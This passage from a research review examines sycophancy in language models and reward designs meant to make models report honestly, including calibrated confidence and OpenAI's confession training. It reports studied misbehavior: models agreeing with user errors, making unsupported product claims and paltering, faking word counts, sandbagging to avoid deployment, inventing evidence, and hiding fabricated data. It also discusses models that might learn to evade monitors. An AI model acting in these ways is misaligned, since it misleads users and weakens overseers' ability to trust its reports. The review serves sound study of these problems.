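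Lowering the approval weight may be less effective under GRPO, which cancels out the size of the gap between rewards when a group contains only two reward values. Suppose half the answers in a group agree with the user's mistake, half correct it, and they differ in no other way. Training then pushes toward agreement if the grader misses the error, and equally hard toward correction if the grader notices it, however small the approval weight is. Over many such questions, the net push is toward agreement if the grader misses the error on more than half of them. The approval weight would matter somewhat again if the answers also differed on other criteria.

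Shapira and colleagues also show that a model's starting behavior limits the effect. If the model almost never agrees with a particular mistake before training, there are few agreeing answers to reinforce.

### How much sycophancy comes from preferences

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that reward models can favor agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they studied the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. For each prompt, they sampled 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the reward model to select among them. As they selected more strongly, two kinds of sycophancy increased: giving kinder feedback on work the user liked, and repeating the user's mistakes.

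Selecting answers this way can greatly magnify a small tendency. If 10% of a model's answers agree with a mistake and the reward model always scores those answers highest, the highest-scoring of 32 answers will agree with the mistake 97% of the time.

The team also compared answers that corrected a user's mistaken belief with convincingly written ones that agreed with it. Both people and reward models preferred the sycophantic answer in a non-negligible share of cases. This research, now three years old, doesn't show that training on preference data always produces flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined three collections of human preferences, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.

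*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that preference training plays only a secondary role in sycophancy. It measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu. Models trained only to imitate good answers were already as sycophantic, on average, as the final models. Across nine comparisons, their scores averaged 100.2% of the final models' scores. The largest later increase was in a model that had reached 85.1% of its final score after imitation training.

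Given these results, preference training probably doesn't explain most of the sycophancy in those models. But the models learned from pairs of answers, without a reward for approval from live users, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's account. GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic between two versions that had both been through post-training.

### Training a shopping assistant to satisfy

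*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines a more extreme case, in which a model had learned to maximize users' immediate satisfaction. The paper uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for the truth.

In their simulated marketplace, an assistant helps a user choose among three products. The user can see only the prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The researchers gave the assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. Each case had 1,200 scenarios. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

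| What the assistant knew | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant had information confirming 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, this fell to 39%, not much better than the 33% it would have reached by making the claim about every product.

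Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. They found that its claims had become less closely tied to those beliefs, though it doesn't seem to have become confused about the facts.

The agreement inequality predicts this result. A user who sees only the price can't notice a false claim about 5G, so q is near zero when the rating comes straight after the conversation. Someone who rates the assistant after using the phone for a week would know the claim was false. This supports OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction, though a delayed rating can't help with the many users who never find out that an answer was wrong.

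The researchers also had a language model look for four kinds of misleading language. Paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression, rose by 57.8% after training. Claims without evidence rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and weasel words such as "many experts say" by 26.8%. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. On the team's broader test of 2,400 scenarios, the increases in misleading language were much smaller, at about 8% to 10% for each kind. Human judges often disagreed about which answers fit these categories, so the counts are less certain than the results in the table.

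Paltering became more common and more harmful after training. An answer that used it lowered the study's measure of how good users' choices were by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterward. The loss from claims without evidence hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. Weasel words did a little harm before training and no measurable harm afterward.

A better fact-checker may not catch paltering. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant says an investment fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. The statement can be true, so even a perfect check for false claims would not flag it. A rubric would need a criterion requiring the answer to mention the risks, and the rubric's author would have to know what they were.

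### Penalizing agreement without rewarding contradiction

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points for agreement, and they derive the smallest deduction that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before preference training. In the stroke-drug example, with a drift penalty of 1, a deduction of about 0.45 points would be enough. In their experiments, rewards favoring agreement were common and changed models' behavior in every configuration tested.

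This correction is designed to prevent sycophancy from increasing, so it would not remove any that the model had already learned. If *Don't Blame The Preferences* is right about where most sycophancy arises, the correction could leave most of it in place.

A developer who can't tell which users are mistaken might deduct points for agreeing with anyone, but then a model could learn to contradict users who are right. Suppose the grader is equally likely to notice a false agreement and a false contradiction, and users prefer agreement by the same amount in both cases. With a deduction of k points for every agreeing answer, the model does better on average by agreeing only with users who are right when:

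bd − aq < k < bd + aq

In the example, k must be between 0.15 and 1.05. Below that range the model still gains by agreeing with mistakes, and above it the model gains by disputing correct statements. If the grader never notices errors, q is zero and no value of k works. A blanket deduction can therefore replace sycophancy with needless disagreement unless the grader has some ability to check facts. This is a practical concern given the finding that preferred answers are often validating for good reason, because the deduction would also apply to those answers.

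Some sycophantic answers contain no explicit agreement that a grader could penalize. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) compared how seven models judged the same actions and opinions when a prompt attributed them to a third party or to the user. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism of the user, most of all when the user seemed lonely or distressed, and they often became noncommittal instead of agreeing outright. A grader could detect this by comparing the two answers, but a check on factual claims would probably miss it.

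### Invented citations fade, tailored praise grows

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) tested whether 50 widely cited claims about language models still hold. They repeated the tests behind the claims on 20 models from eight developers that were released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to the results by release date and estimated how much of the original effect remained on September 30, 2026. They called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

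By that standard, 22 claims had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had become stronger. One of the expired claims was about invented citations. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT (using GPT-3.5) cited in short literature reviews were fake. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any when given the same prompts, though some other recent models still do.

Newer models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, and six of the 11 claims about sycophancy and deception no longer hold. But newer models are more inclined to praise whatever the user prefers, which resembles the kinder feedback that Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured in 2023.

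The agreement inequality may explain the difference. A grader can look up a citation or compare an answer with a key, and so is likely to notice an error. No answer key shows how good a user's poem is, so a grader has little basis for marking down excessive praise. Queen and Zou compared finished models and did not test what caused the changes. Newer models also know more, which could explain why they invent fewer citations and stick to correct answers.

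*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the chat interface and found that ChatGPT-5, released after the rollback, was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, although the updated models still showed substantial levels of these behaviors. When the researchers tested one model through the same API two months apart, its behavior had completely reversed, so a single audit can quickly go out of date.

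## Scoring honesty apart from the answer: stated confidence and confessions

The GPT-4o update combined correctness and user approval in one reward, so approval could make up for lost accuracy. Some researchers instead have the model produce a separate output that is scored for honesty. In one design, the model states how likely its answer is to be right. In another, it answers and then reports whether it followed its instructions.

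### Paying for the right percentage

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to follow each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

A model that states 60% earns 0.84 if it is right and −0.36 if it is wrong. If it states 100%, it earns 1 or −1. When the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected reward simplifies to:

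expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, whatever p is. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper". The table shows how much a model loses by overstating or understating its confidence.

| True chance of being right | States the true chance | States 100% | States half the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

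The best available reward, p², also rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward based only on how accurate the stated confidence is would lack this incentive, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with such a reward, its accuracy fell to zero.

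Adding a point for correctness fixes this only if the confidence penalty has a limit. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, puts no limit on the penalty for a confident error. An honest attempt then has a negative expected reward whenever the model is less than about 65% sure, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% stated confidence scores zero. In a toy task of predicting the next draw from five options, the log-score version almost always gave an invalid answer, while the squared-error version got 34.4% right. On real questions the log-score version didn't fail this way, but it was slightly less accurate than RLCR.

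With RLCR, the developer also doesn't have to choose a penalty for errors. Under the split-point rule described earlier, a right answer earns 1 minus the cut-off and a wrong one loses the cut-off. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the cut-off, its RLCR reward is twice its split-point score averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 100%. A ternary reward trains a model for one cut-off, but a developer using RLCR can choose the cut-off after training, for example by hiding every answer with a stated confidence below 75%.

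But RLCR never rewards a model for withholding an answer, since the expected reward for answering, p², is above zero even when p is 1%. The model still gives its guess and states low confidence in it.

### How well the numbers matched

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

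| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on mathematics, RLCR again matched the accuracy of correctness-only training (72.7% against 72.9%) and had a lower calibration error (0.10 against 0.26). Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

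A model can have low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigned 62% confidence to every HotpotQA answer would have almost no calibration error, and its average squared error would be about 0.235. RLCR's was 0.21, only slightly better. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, RLCR's model assigned higher confidence to the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In mathematics, a second large model trained to predict which answers were right scored 78% on this measure, against RLCR's 67%.

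RLCR doesn't fully separate honesty from the answer, because the confidence term also affects how the model learns to answer. Damani and colleagues tried a stricter separation. They started from a model trained only for correctness and applied the confidence reward only to the uncertainty analysis and the stated confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08, but the stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, at 53%. They suspect that the starting model was poorly suited to further training, or that learning both skills together helps each.

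The method also needs a grader that knows the right answer, because the model learns to state its chance of being marked right. If the grader accepts one in five wrong answers, a model with a 50% chance of being right scores highest on average by stating 60%.

### A report after the answer

Confession training does not require an answer key. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a report with three parts: the instructions and goals the answer should have met, an analysis of whether it met each one, and any uncertainties or judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats loses none of that reward by admitting it.

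In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences without making the counts match, which could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its report, the model listed the word counts as an instruction it had failed to follow.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination, instruction violations and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed must be higher. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations.

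The same summary breaks down the results of five hallucination tests:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations, and it falsely confessed in about a fifth of the answers that had none. These rates are approximate because the four shares add up to only 95.3%. More than one in five confessions were false. A developer who used these confessions to screen answers would catch most hallucinations but also discard a fair number of good answers.

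OpenAI says that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. This seriously limits the use of confessions for factual questions, because a model that has learned a false date would report no error when it gives that date.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a later, improved training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often listed the misbehavior as a failed objective, whereas earlier it tended to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), where the confessions got worse. The prompt in that test says that a model scoring above 50% won't be deployed. In most of the confessions that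 failed to report sandbagging, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

### When admitting it pays

A model that can fool the grader of its answers might also fool the grader of its reports. Barak and colleagues argue that the method can still work when the report's grader is just as fallible, provided that honesty is the easiest way to satisfy it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If a false denial would also get past the report's grader 50% of the time, confessing still has the higher expected reward as long as that grader accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time. It should, because the model can point to the trick in its code.

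OpenAI tested this on the word-count task by using the same weak model to grade both answers and reports. The model being trained learned to exploit the grader with its answers, so the grader missed more and more failures. Over the same period, the trained model's reports became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its failures.

This is good evidence for faults that are easy to check once someone points them out, but an invented clinical trial may be harder. A grader that can't look up the trial has little evidence for or against a denial. If it detects a false denial 2% of the time and wrongly marks down a confession 5% of the time, the denial scores higher on average than the confession. The model could also confess to a small formatting fault and leave out the invented trial, and a grader that hadn't noticed the invention would think the confession was complete.

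Models can also confess convincingly to things that never happened. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests whether models confess to hidden quirks that researchers had implanted. Its control model had no implanted quirk but still gave a specific, sinister-sounding account of its goals. The question largely determined the details. This model hadn't had OpenAI's confession training, but the example is a reason not to treat a detailed confession as proof.

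### An honest report on a fabricated answer

A separate reward for honesty doesn't change the incentives for the answer. In the clinical-trials example, the padded list earned 0.8 under the weighted sum and the candid answer earned 0.6. If each comes with an accurate report worth one point, the totals are 1.8 and 1.6, so the padded list still scores higher. OpenAI accepts this, writing that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." The company sees confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis.

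In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found little sign that training a model to recognize its fabrications makes it produce fewer of them. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical court cases, with a reward for persuading a simulated juror to convict. Against a stubborn juror, invented evidence rose from about one claim per case to more than six. With added training in spotting such claims, the models became almost perfect at spotting them but used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before. Penalizing those tactics directly worked much better, though it made the models somewhat less persuasive.

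### One model, two outputs

The same learned parameters produce both the answer and the confession. Barak and colleagues count this as an advantage because the model writing the confession has access to the internal computation behind the answer, including reasoning it never wrote down.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional "observer" role, trained only to answer questions accurately about what the model's ordinary assistant role had done or would do. The observer scored 0.907 at telling misbehavior such as sycophancy, lying and cheating from acceptable behavior, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An outside model reading the transcripts scored 0.828. Two larger models that learned from the observer's training data, but didn't share the assistant's weights, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

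The separate role also helped, but less. Training the assistant directly in the same way gave a score of 0.877, and a more general form of honesty training gave 0.864. In a second stage, the researchers had the observer reason before stating a probability and scored some of its predictions by squared error, much as RLCR does. This raised the observer's score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, which was still below its score when it answered without reasoning first. All of these results come from one model, and the cheating test had only 40 examples.

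Because the two outputs share weights, training one can also change the other. In Wei, Desai and colleagues' experiment, persuasion training without the added detection practice made the models worse at recognizing invented evidence, even when the researchers asked about it outside the courtroom role. A reward for persuasive answers could therefore damage the knowledge that an honest report depends on. In the observer study, the side effect was helpful. The assistant itself became easier to monitor, and the score for direct follow-up questions rose from 0.776 to 0.892.

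*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model answers, so training the persona can't alter those answers. But the persona may not stay accurate if developers later retrain the main model.

### Who reads the second output

A stated confidence can appear beside the answer, but OpenAI's confessions come only in response to a system message, so a user wouldn't see one unless the developer chose to show it. A developer could use a confession to withhold an answer or attach a warning. Using it to penalize the answer in training would be riskier, because the model would then lose reward by confessing. *Introspective Oversight* similarly advises against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

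In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of worrying behavior with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026). In one of them, according to Li Jia's *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"* (2026), a Chinese news report, a model couldn't find the data it needed, made up plausible historical values, and concealed this until someone asked explicitly. The case suggests that asking directly can be useful, and a routine request for a confession might have revealed the fabrication sooner.

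A confession covers only what the model is asked to report. Barak and colleagues think a model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal problems nobody had thought to look for. In their early comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning. But many of the tests concerned the influence of hints or biases, which confessions weren't designed to report.

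In January 2026, researchers working on confession training hoped to add it to all of OpenAI's production reinforcement learning, since it needs no answer key. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a deployed model that uses it. No heading in the alignment and monitorability chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions confessions, though headings are weak evidence about how the company trained the model.
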